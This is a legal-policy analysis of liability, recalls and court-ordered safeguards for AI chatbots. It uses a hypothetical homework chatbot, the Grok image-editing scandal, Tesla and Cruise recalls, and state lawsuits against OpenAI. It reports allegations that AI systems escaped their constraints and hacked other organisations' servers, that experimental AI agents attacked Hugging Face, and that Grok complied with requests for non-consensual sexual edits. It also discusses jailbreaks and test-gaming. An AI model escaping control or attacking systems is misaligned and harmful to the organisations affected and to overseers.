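In New York, Ashley St. Clair is suing xAI because Grok turned photographs of her into sexual images at users' request. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists strict liability claims for design, manufacture and missing warnings. A filter on image requests would be an obvious alternative design. Google must defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist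 Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but that is a defamation case and so offers little guidance on defects.

Congress could settle nationally whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would allow product liability claims against AI developers, including claims for design defect, failure to warn and breach of express warranty. According to the National Law Review, it would also make companies that deploy an AI system liable if they misuse it and harm someone. Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. The bill does not appear to have become law. If it did, a provider could not defeat a claim under the act simply by calling its chatbot a service, but the parties would still argue about whether a filter made the design safe enough.

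### The filter as evidence for both sides

A cheap filter is often the easiest alternative design for a claimant to prove. Suppose the parents' expert takes a classifier that was on sale in February, sets its threshold so that it blocks one harmless message in 200, and runs the girl's conversation through it. If the classifier blocks the reply, the parents can show that a safer design existed, that it would have worked for her, and what it cost. They don't have to propose a different model or explain how its weights would have turned out.

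McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) raises the question of whether a "safer" algorithm is simply a less effective one. A filter's false-positive rate also helps here, because a jury can weigh the messages wrongly blocked against the injuries prevented.

The filter helps Studybell defend against a claim by the boy who gets past it in May. The company can argue that its design now includes the obvious precaution, so his lawyers have to identify a further improvement, such as a lower threshold, a better classifier or a retrained model. In a state that follows section 2(b), they also have to show that leaving out that improvement made the filtered product unreasonably dangerous. They may fail if the improvement would prevent few injuries and block many ordinary questions.

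The girl's parents may not be allowed to tell a jury that Studybell added a filter on 20 March. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A claimant can't use them to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear that a jury would treat them as an admission of fault.

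The rule has exceptions. The parents could mention the filter if Studybell denied that one was feasible, for example by testifying in March's case that no classifier could catch such replies without ruining the product. They could also use it to contradict a misleading witness, though judges keep that exception narrow so that it doesn't defeat the rule. A careful lawyer for Studybell would therefore concede that a filter was possible and argue that leaving it out was reasonable.

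The rule excludes only some of the evidence the parents might want to use. It doesn't apply to a filter that a competitor was already using in February, or to Studybell's own prototype from January. Many federal courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident even when they exclude the repair that followed, so the jury might see Studybell's test results even if it doesn't hear about the new filter. The rule also doesn't apply to the boy's case, because Studybell added the filter before he was hurt.

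California's courts are more open to this evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when an off-road vehicle plunged into a canyon blamed its aluminium gearbox. The California Supreme Court let him show that the manufacturer had later switched to iron, holding that the state's version of the rule did not apply to strict liability. The court reasoned that a company that sells thousands of vehicles will not leave a danger in place and invite more lawsuits merely to keep evidence from one jury.

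| What the parents want to prove with the filter of 20 March | Federal court | California state court |
|---|---|---|
| Studybell was negligent | Barred | Barred |
| The chatbot's design was defective | Barred | Allowed under *Ault* |
| A filter was feasible | Allowed if Studybell disputes it | Allowed on the defect claim; on negligence, if Studybell disputes it |

The reasoning in *Ault* fits a hosted chatbot well. If Studybell left the fault in place, it would expose all its pupils to the same danger the next day, so it has strong reasons to fix the fault even if a jury might later hear about the fix. The argument is weaker for a minor fault, or for a small company that expects only one serious lawsuit.

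Federal courts usually apply Rule 407 even when state law governs the rest of a claim, so the choice of court can decide what a jury hears. For example, if the two suits over the Soelberg killing both reach trial on a strict liability claim, the state jury could hear about safeguards that OpenAI added afterwards, but the federal jury normally could not. In *Garcia*, a federal case, Rule 407 would have made it hard to use Character.AI's later ban on open-ended chat for under-18s to prove a defect.

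### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, which settles for chatbots marketed after 9 December 2026 whether they count as products. American courts are still arguing about that question. European claimants don't have to propose an alternative design, but an affordable filter that competitors already use can still help their case, because it affects what people may reasonably expect.

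The directive has no equivalent of Rule 407, so the parents can use the filter of 20 March as evidence of a defect, though it isn't enough to prove one on its own.

A manufacturer is responsible for its software as long as it controls it. Under Article 4, control includes being able to supply updates, directly or through another company. If the manufacturer keeps control after launch, the court considers when that control ended. A hosted chatbot never leaves its manufacturer's control, so a court would presumably judge Studybell's app by what people could expect on the day of the injury.

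Studybell could therefore be liable for neglecting a filter that once worked well. Suppose pupils adopt new slang for self-harm over the summer, and by September the classifier misses it. If retraining the classifier was necessary to keep the chatbot safe, the company can't escape liability by proving that it was good enough in March. But the directive does not require anyone to supply updates. According to the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable if the owner fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied. That could matter for a filter that runs on a child's phone, but not for one on Studybell's servers.

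The directive also helps claimants get evidence, which can be difficult in European countries where courts rarely order companies to hand over internal documents. If the parents present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order Studybell to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. This could include the classifier's list of forbidden content, its threshold, its test results and its scores for the girl's messages. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. American courts can already order such disclosure, sometimes very quickly. In the stalking case against OpenAI, filed on 9 April, the judge gave the company until 17 April to hand over the man's chat logs, Bloomberg Government reports.

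The parents still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but under Article 10 the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

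If a homework chatbot answers a child's plain request with self-harm advice, the parents could well call that an obvious malfunction. That argument would be harder to make about a reply that someone obtained after hours of trying to defeat the filter.

The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The claimant must still show that the defect or the link is likely. Under the recitals, someone suing over an AI system need not explain how it works to show this difficulty. That would help the parents if Studybell had never recorded its classifier's scores and so had nothing to disclose. In every case the company can rebut the presumption, for instance with reliable tests showing that the chatbot almost never gave such advice.

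Studybell has another possible defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the chatbot. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what Studybell's own engineers knew. By 2026, researchers had published many studies of how chatbots fail and how users get past filters, so Studybell would find the defence hard to prove for a harmful reply to a plain request. It might have a better chance with an entirely new kind of attack, unless the country concerned had excluded the defence, as the directive allows in some circumstances.

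## Repair after release: recalls, software patches and court-ordered safeguards

By the evening of 3 March, Studybell knew that its chatbot could give a child self-harm advice, and other pupils were still using it. Whatever a court decides about that day's reply, separate rules cover what a company must do once it learns of a danger in a product that people already have. Judges and legislators wrote most of them with physical goods in mind, so some fit a hosted chatbot better than others.

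### Warnings and recalls in American law

Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes a seller liable for failing to warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. That depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the danger.
- It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
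- The risk is great enough to justify the effort.

Studybell has an account for every pupil, whereas a chainsaw maker may not know who owns its saws. Even after adding the filter, Studybell has reason to write to some pupils, because those who received harmful replies in February may still have them in their chat history, and their parents probably don't know. Studybell could search its logs, remove those replies and contact the families. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, section 10 plausibly requires Studybell to contact them, and ordinary negligence law might require this even if the court doesn't.

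Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Recalls are expensive, and the drafters thought agencies were better placed than juries to decide when one is worthwhile. California's standard jury instructions go further and allow a finding of negligence if a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or retrofitted the product. Even under the narrower rule, if Studybell told schools that it had corrected the chatbot but forgot the voice version, a court could treat that as a careless recall.

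Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours. After a hearing, the Commission can order a recall, which requires the company to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. A filter could count as a repair. But the act covers an "article" for use in places such as homes and schools, and it is doubtful that a chatbot running on a remote server qualifies. A talking toy that used Studybell's model would clearly be covered.

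### Recalls under European law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. A manufacturer with reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform consumers and the authorities. In a recall, it must normally offer consumers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, at no charge. The regulation covers any "item" meant for consumers, including those supplied free or as part of a service, and treats a product's learning functions as relevant to its safety. Unlike the new liability directive, it does not expressly include software, so lawyers can still dispute whether it covers a chatbot supplied without a device.

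The AI Act is a better fit because it was written for software. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A recall under the act includes disabling a system, so Studybell could carry one out by switching off its servers.

Article 20 applies only to high-risk systems, however, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for. A chatbot that explains algebra is probably not high-risk, but one that grades pupils and uses the grades to steer their lessons may be. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, though some of the act's bans, such as the one on sexual deepfake systems, take effect sooner.

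Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

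The article does not specify how a provider should reduce the risk, so the provider could offer a better classifier. The provider would have less choice if the Commission asked it to withdraw the model, because adding a classifier would leave the model on the market. The power over systemic risks is unlikely to affect Studybell, because the act reserves that power for the most capable models.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

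The closest precedent for judging an external safeguard as a recall remedy comes from cars. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles over Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla sent the fix as a software update, so owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the danger coming, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little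 to keep drivers' attention. It also found that Tesla stood out from its competitors by combining weak driver monitoring with a system that people could use in so many conditions.

Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed the recall. It left the driving system in place and changed the controls around it. According to the recall notice, quoted by Teslarati, the update made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching the steering feature on and off. It also added checks when drivers used the feature away from controlled-access highways, and it suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These measures closely resemble a chatbot's warnings, usage checks and account bans.

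On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) says the agency is examining whether the controls deal with misuse, with drivers' confusion about which mode the car is in, and with use in places Autopilot isn't designed for. It gives several reasons for concern:

- Cars that already had the update had been in 20 crashes.
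- NHTSA's preliminary tests of updated cars raised doubts.
- One part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it.
- Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems but had not made them part of the recall.

In one of those tests, with the car's camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

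The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than the tests. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types (hitting something ahead, losing grip, and switching off the steering by accident) in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. Twenty in four months is a lower rate, five a month, but some cars received the update later than others, and crash reports can arrive late. Without the number of miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, these figures can't show whether the roads became safer. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash, because its cars mostly report those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag.

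By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla had therefore delivered its remedy, but the figure does not measure whether the remedy worked. The agency does not appear to have closed its review by early December 2026.

A regulator could ask Studybell much the same questions about its filter: whether pupils still get harmful replies, whether the filter changes the replies in test conversations, whether pupils can turn it off, and whether the company has since changed anything else without saying so.

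### Cruise's robotaxi recall

In November 2023, a month before Tesla's recall, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the driving software itself. On 2 October, a car in San Francisco had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The recall changed the software so that the cars would stay where they were after a crash of this kind.

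Better alerts would not have helped because the cars had no drivers. Cruise ran the whole fleet, much as Studybell runs its own servers, so it could keep every car off the road until it had updated the software. The suspension mattered at least as much as the patch because it protected the public while the company worked on the software. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million because its early crash reports left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise returned to driverless service, so nobody found out how well the new software would have worked.

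### Where the comparison with cars fails

The Autopilot recall makes external safeguards look weaker than they can be, because Tesla's alerts relied on drivers who had stopped paying attention to respond. An output classifier doesn't need the user's cooperation.

In other respects, a chatbot is harder to repair than a car. Some drivers do defeat monitoring systems, but the obstacles a car must detect, such as parked lorries, don't adapt to software updates, whereas chatbot users look for jailbreaks and share them. NHTSA could also test one driving feature in a limited range of situations. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on almost anything, so testing it on last month's failures does little to predict next month's.

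Crashes are also easier to count than harmful chatbot conversations. A crash usually leaves visible damage, and a standing federal order requires carmakers to report many crashes involving driver-assistance systems. A harmful conversation may leave no trace outside the provider's logs, and people can disagree about whether it caused the injury that followed. No US agency appears to have the combination of incident reports, testing staff and power to demand a better remedy for chatbots that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has for cars. State attorneys general have asked courts to provide some of that oversight.

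### What the states want from OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The attorney general's complaint alleges that ChatGPT lacks age verification and parental consent, was inadequately tested for safety, and pretends to have human emotions. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that the state wants civil penalties and an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. According to KION, the attorney general said OpenAI ultimately needs to "change their programming".

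In September, Florida sought an emergency order to stop OpenAI temporarily from developing new models without independent safety approval, and to limit ChatGPT's interactions with minors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers. OpenAI said it supported practical AI policies and additional safeguards. The court does not appear to have granted the request.

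Texas sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Hetzscholdt (2026) published an analysis of the petition, *Texas’s lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI’s misleading safety claims*, under the byline "ChatGPT-6", although OpenAI is the defendant. According to the analysis, the state's two main requests are that OpenAI stop providing ChatGPT to minors in Texas and that it release no new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator has accepted its safeguards.

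The analysis also notes that one of the two Texas laws in the case may not apply to private conversations with ChatGPT, because it mostly covers services where users have profiles and see one another's posts. If a court agreed, Texas would depend mainly on its law against deceptive trade practices. OpenAI could then argue that the remedy for a misleading advertisement is to correct it, and that a ban on teenage users goes too far.

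The eight suits of 14 October raise the same difficulty. Bernard and Hendrix report that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately, but that the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Arizona presents its case as one about deception in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. But in their complaints, the states also fault the product itself for flattering users, imitating human emotion and giving dangerous medical advice.

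The table sorts the orders Florida and Texas have requested by where each fix would be made. It also includes faults that other states allege, because an order to correct a fault would have to address its source.

| State | Order requested or fault alleged | Where the fix would go |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Request: no ChatGPT for minors | External safeguard |
| Texas | Request: no new model without an evaluator's approval | Either, depending on what the evaluator accepts |
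| Florida | Request: limits on ChatGPT's interactions with minors | External safeguard |
| Florida | Request: no data from under-13s without consent | External safeguard |
| Florida | Request: no new models developed without approval | Stops changes to the weights until someone approves them |
| The eight October states | Fault: guardrails that are easy to get round | Mostly external safeguards |
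| The eight October states | Fault: flattery and imitation of human emotion | Mostly the weights, partly the system prompt |
| The eight October states | Fault: unfounded claims about safety | Neither, if OpenAI corrects the claims |

None of the requests in the table would require OpenAI to retrain an existing model or make it unlearn something. The states' lawyers may prefer access limits because a judge can understand them and an inspector can check them. Requesting these limits also means the lawyers don't have to prove that retraining would work.

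Kentucky's case against Character.AI also focuses on external safeguards. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General alleges that the company lacks effective age verification, parental controls and adequate content filtering. He also disputes whether the company's later removal of open-ended chat for minors was a complete ban.

California's suit against OpenAI shows why an order limited to the public product might fail to address the danger. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, concerns hundreds of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. The agents were running on experimental models that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately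 leaves them off during testing. A better filter on ChatGPT would not have stopped that attack, so an order meant to prevent similar ones would have to cover how OpenAI isolates and monitors models before release.

### The Meta judgment

The California Attorney General's office and its counterparts in other states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children. Trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, the judge entered a consent judgment (a settlement that becomes a court order) with detailed limits on use. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories settled for up to $17.1 billion, while Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

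A judgment requires Meta to cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide like counts by default, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta has six months from the judgment to make the changes. An inspector can check all three with a test account, without studying how Meta's software chooses posts.

The settlement's rules are easy to enforce, but that doesn't show that they protect anyone. A teenager can still spend two hours looking at harmful posts, or claim to be an adult. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* makes nine recommendations for overseeing the settlement, focused on whether it measurably reduces the risks to young people. A similar order against OpenAI would need the same focus.

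### What past remedies suggest

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 100 earlier settlements and orders to suggest what courts should require of social media and chatbot companies. Several of its authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing OpenAI, so their support for strong orders is unsurprising. The examples are still useful because they show what courts and companies have already accepted.

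Some of those examples closely resemble external safeguards for AI. A settlement with the e-cigarette company JUUL limited how much a customer could buy, to prevent bulk purchases for resale to minors. Another, with Thomson Reuters, capped the number of results its people-search tool returned. Settlements with Honda and General Motors went further and required changes to product design.

Chapman and colleagues recommend that courts prohibit the specific features that cause harm. Where a ban for everyone would go too far, they want the safer setting to be the default, because most people never change a default. For minors, they suggest a standard version of a chatbot without features that mimic a human. A provider could partly do this through the system prompt, but Chapman and colleagues note that a company's training decisions can unintentionally increase flattery. OpenAI's experience with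 GPT-4o suggests that an order against flattery would sometimes require a model with different weights.

The paper expresses less confidence in tools that users must find and switch on, since few people do. It still recommends requiring parental controls and ways to report harm, because some users need them. It leaves out remedies that depend mainly on asking for consent, and it doesn't generally recommend employee training, which is common in federal consent decrees but hasn't been shown to improve design. Where a company obtained data unlawfully, the paper recommends making it delete the data or give up what it gained. In some cases, this remedy has extended to the model itself.

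### Why an order has to be specific

EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida wants the court to make OpenAI comply with the state's law on unfair and deceptive practices. OpenAI already has to obey that law, and an order that only repeated this duty would not specify what its engineers must change or how the judge could check compliance. Violating an injunction can be punished as contempt of court, which is why federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the company must do or stop doing. Many states have similar rules.

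A federal appeals court applied this principle to computer security in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme after a file with thousands of patients' details became available on a file-sharing network. The court threw out the order because it set no standard clear enough for a judge to enforce. An order to "maintain reasonable safeguards against self-harm advice" might fail for the same reason.

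An order can also be too specific. If a judge required Studybell to use a particular classifier at a threshold of 0.5, the company might have to keep it after a better one appeared or pupils found a way round it. The safer approach is to fix a few simple measures and then set a result that the company can reach however it likes. An order for Studybell might say:

- The company must keep detailed self-harm advice out of replies in every version that pupils can use, including voice and apps built by other firms.
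- At most 0.5% of an independent tester's conversations may produce such advice.
- The chatbot may wrongly refuse at most 1% of ordinary questions about health and literature.
- No pupil may be able to switch the protection off.

These numbers are illustrations, and a court would need evidence about what is achievable before choosing its own. The limit on wrong refusals matters because Studybell could otherwise meet the safety target by refusing to discuss anything sad. The company could comply with an order like this by using a filter, retraining the model or doing both. The judge would only have to decide whether the pupils' version meets the target, not which method is better.

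### How to test compliance

A tester needs to run enough conversations to check whether a chatbot meets a 0.5% target. As with repeated attacks on a filter, if the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can choose *n* so that a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 0.5% would have only a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure.

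| Highest failure rate allowed | Conversations needed, if none may fail |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

However, a test that allows no failures will often reject a good product. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.25%, half the limit, would fail the 598-conversation test 78% of the time. A longer test that tolerates some failures works better. If the test used 5,000 conversations and allowed up to 16 failures, a chatbot at the 0.5% limit would pass about 4% of the time, while one at 0.25% would pass about 87% of the time.

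The order also has to specify what kinds of conversations count. Plain questions from distressed teenagers and attacks by professional red-teamers need separate targets. The tester should keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or Studybell could train its classifier to pass the test without improving it otherwise. The test should run on the live service, through ordinary accounts, to check that the filter is connected.

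Chapman and colleagues would give this work to an independent monitor with the power to audit. They also recommend "universal-holdout experiments", in which a small group of users doesn't receive the changes, so that researchers can compare the two groups over time. This is a good way to measure the effect of a daily time limit, but a bad way to test Studybell's filter, because some children would go without protection. The company could instead run old conversations through the chatbot with the filter on and off, which puts no pupil at risk. Chapman and colleagues also propose protections for independent researchers, which would let outsiders look for weaknesses without fear of a lawsuit.

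Regular reports can show what happens between audits if the company counts the right things. Tesla's data came mostly from crashes that set off an airbag, and a provider that reports only the messages its classifier flagged would similarly leave out the harmful ones it missed. Reviewing a random sample of the messages the filter let through isn't enough either. If the filter misses 20 in a million, a reviewer who reads 10,000 will most likely find none. The monitor should therefore read mainly messages that scored just below the threshold, along with a smaller random sample and any complaints from parents or schools.

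Studybell should also have to report serious incidents within days and give the monitor its log of changes to the prompt, threshold and model. If harmful replies increase in May, the monitor can then see whether the increase began with a new jailbreak or the company's update.

Finally, the order should specify what happens after a failed test. Studybell might get two weeks to improve the filter or retrain the model. If the chatbot still failed, Studybell would have to close the pupils' version until it passed. Without that deadline, the company could remain in breach for months, with the same chatbot answering children while lawyers argued about the next step.

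## Regulators' standards: what counts as an adequate safety measure

A judge who orders Studybell to fix its chatbot can set a failure rate and a test. Regulators more often have to decide whether a particular filter satisfies a general phrase in a statute, such as "proportionate measures". In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs, several regulators had to assess the same fix at once.

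### Three changes to Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, X gave its users a tool for editing images with Grok. Users could reply to a woman's photograph asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes edits that undressed children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes showed them being physically harmed.

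Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that examined a sample of 20,000 pictures and extrapolated to 11 days of Grok's output. The group counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, a broader category than the legal one, so the number of illegal images may have been lower. Even so, a filter that stopped 99% of the 23,000 images would have let 230 through in those 11 days.

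The company then made three changes.

| Date (2026) | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying users could ask Grok for images in public posts on X | The same edits by paying users, and by anyone in the separate Grok app |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X stopped editing real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too | Edits in the separate app |
| 14 January | A regional block on generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear on X, where this is illegal | Requests from other countries, from people who hid their location, and in the separate app |

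The paywall reduced the number of people who could make the edits and linked each user to a payment card, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people just as before. A European Commission spokesman said it made no difference whether the user had paid. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims.

The block for all users was a much better fix because it dealt with the pictures themselves. X didn't explain how the block worked, but it applied to only some ways of reaching Grok, which suggests an external safeguard rather than a change to the model's weights.

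Journalists soon tested the routes that X had left open. On 16 January, The Guardian reported using the separate app to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised or humiliating edits, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop small enough to be chance with so few requests.

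Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing images in such large numbers. The safeguard seems to have worked fairly well where X had applied it. But a filter on X does little for a woman whose photograph someone edits in the app, especially if he can then post the result on X.

### How the authorities responded

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). X brought in the paywall on the day of the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation three days later. On 15 January Ofcom called the block for all users "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open to establish what had gone wrong and what X was doing about it.

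The European Commission told X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok, and later said it would assess the changes of 14 January. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced these risks before it built Grok's functions into the platform.

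Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days and restored access some weeks later, after the company promised safeguards. California's Attorney General opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later, so the new block did not satisfy him either. Britain's and Ireland's data protection authorities opened inquiries in February. That month, 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people, which, according to Biometric Update, singled out image tools built into widely used social media platforms.

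As of early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the Commission appears to have reached a final decision. Vergnolle calls the Commission's case a critical test of the Digital Services Act, and asks what anyone can expect on more contested content if regulators can't enforce the law on child abuse images.

The European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta give some idea of how it will judge X's fix. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The act requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta's fell short, partly because the company had identified the risk and left it largely unchanged through four annual reports. The Commission suggests that Meta could verify advertisers, make it easier to report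 scams in bulk and train its reviewers better. Meta can still contest the findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

If the Commission takes the same approach to Grok, X will need figures showing that harmful edits on the platform fell after 14 January and stayed low. X has a stronger case than Meta in one respect, because it changed its product within weeks. But "nudify" apps were already notorious when X launched the tool, so it can't easily say that the misuse surprised it.

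### A repair doesn't erase an earlier breach

Ofcom welcomed the fix but carried on investigating because it has to decide whether X "has failed, or is failing" to comply with the Online Safety Act (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The block of 14 January helps X to show that it is no longer failing, but it is little evidence of whether X complied in the weeks before.

Some duties can't be met late. The act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. If X released the editing tool without doing that, it broke the duty on the day of the release, and adding a filter later can't undo the breach. The same would be true of Studybell if a law required it to test its chatbot with messages from distressed teenagers before launch.

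A repair has more influence on the penalty. Ofcom can fine a company for a breach that has ended, up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Its strongest power is to ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to stop doing business with it. Ofcom reserves this for the most serious cases in which the breach continues. Fixing the product quickly may therefore spare a provider these orders but not a fine.

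A regulator can also decide that a repaired fault isn't worth pursuing. During the investigation, Ofcom found that X's age checks sometimes let users see pornography without proving they were adults. X fixed this at once. On 14 October, Ofcom announced that it would set aside the child-protection part of the case and concentrate on illegal content. It made no findings on child protection and may return to that part if new information appears.

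X couldn't have counted on that result. The fault arose only under particular conditions and had no direct link to the reports about Grok that started the case, so Ofcom lost little by not pursuing it further. The decision doesn't establish whether there was a breach, so neither X nor an injured person can cite it as proof on that point.

Ofcom can also keep checking a company's safety measures, as a middle option between closing a case and imposing a penalty. Ofcom (2026) reports that X has begun sending it quarterly accounts of how the company handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. Similar accounts for image edits would show whether the January block still works after each update to Grok, provided they cover the separate app. Covering the app may be difficult under British law, because the Online Safety Act mainly applies to search engines, pornography sites and services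 where people see one another's posts, so a chatbot that someone uses alone can fall outside it.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

European lawmakers responded to Grok and the nudify apps with a rule that applies to the AI system itself, whether or not it is attached to a social network. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two points to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

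Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material that shows no real child. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international network of hotlines that take reports of such material, explains that the rule covers two kinds of provider. Under Article 5(1a), a provider may not put a system on the EU market if either of these is true:

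- Making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

External safeguards matter only for the second kind of provider. A company can keep a general-purpose image editor on the market if its safeguards are good enough, even though the model could produce the forbidden pictures. Adding a filter that sometimes refuses doesn't make an app lawful if the company advertises it for undressing classmates.

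Suppose that Studybell adds an image editor in the autumn of 2026 so that pupils can put themselves into historical scenes. A boy could upload a photograph of a girl in his class and ask for a nude picture of her. After Grok, Studybell could not claim that this was unforeseeable. If the editor would produce the picture, and would do so again for another pupil, Studybell's case depends entirely on its safeguards.

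The meaning of "reproducible" is less clear when a safeguard fails at random. If a request gets through once in 200 tries, the boy will probably fail at first but succeed if he makes enough attempts. A regulator could fairly call that failure reproducible if Studybell let him keep trying, but the label would be much harder to justify if Studybell locked his account after the third blocked request.

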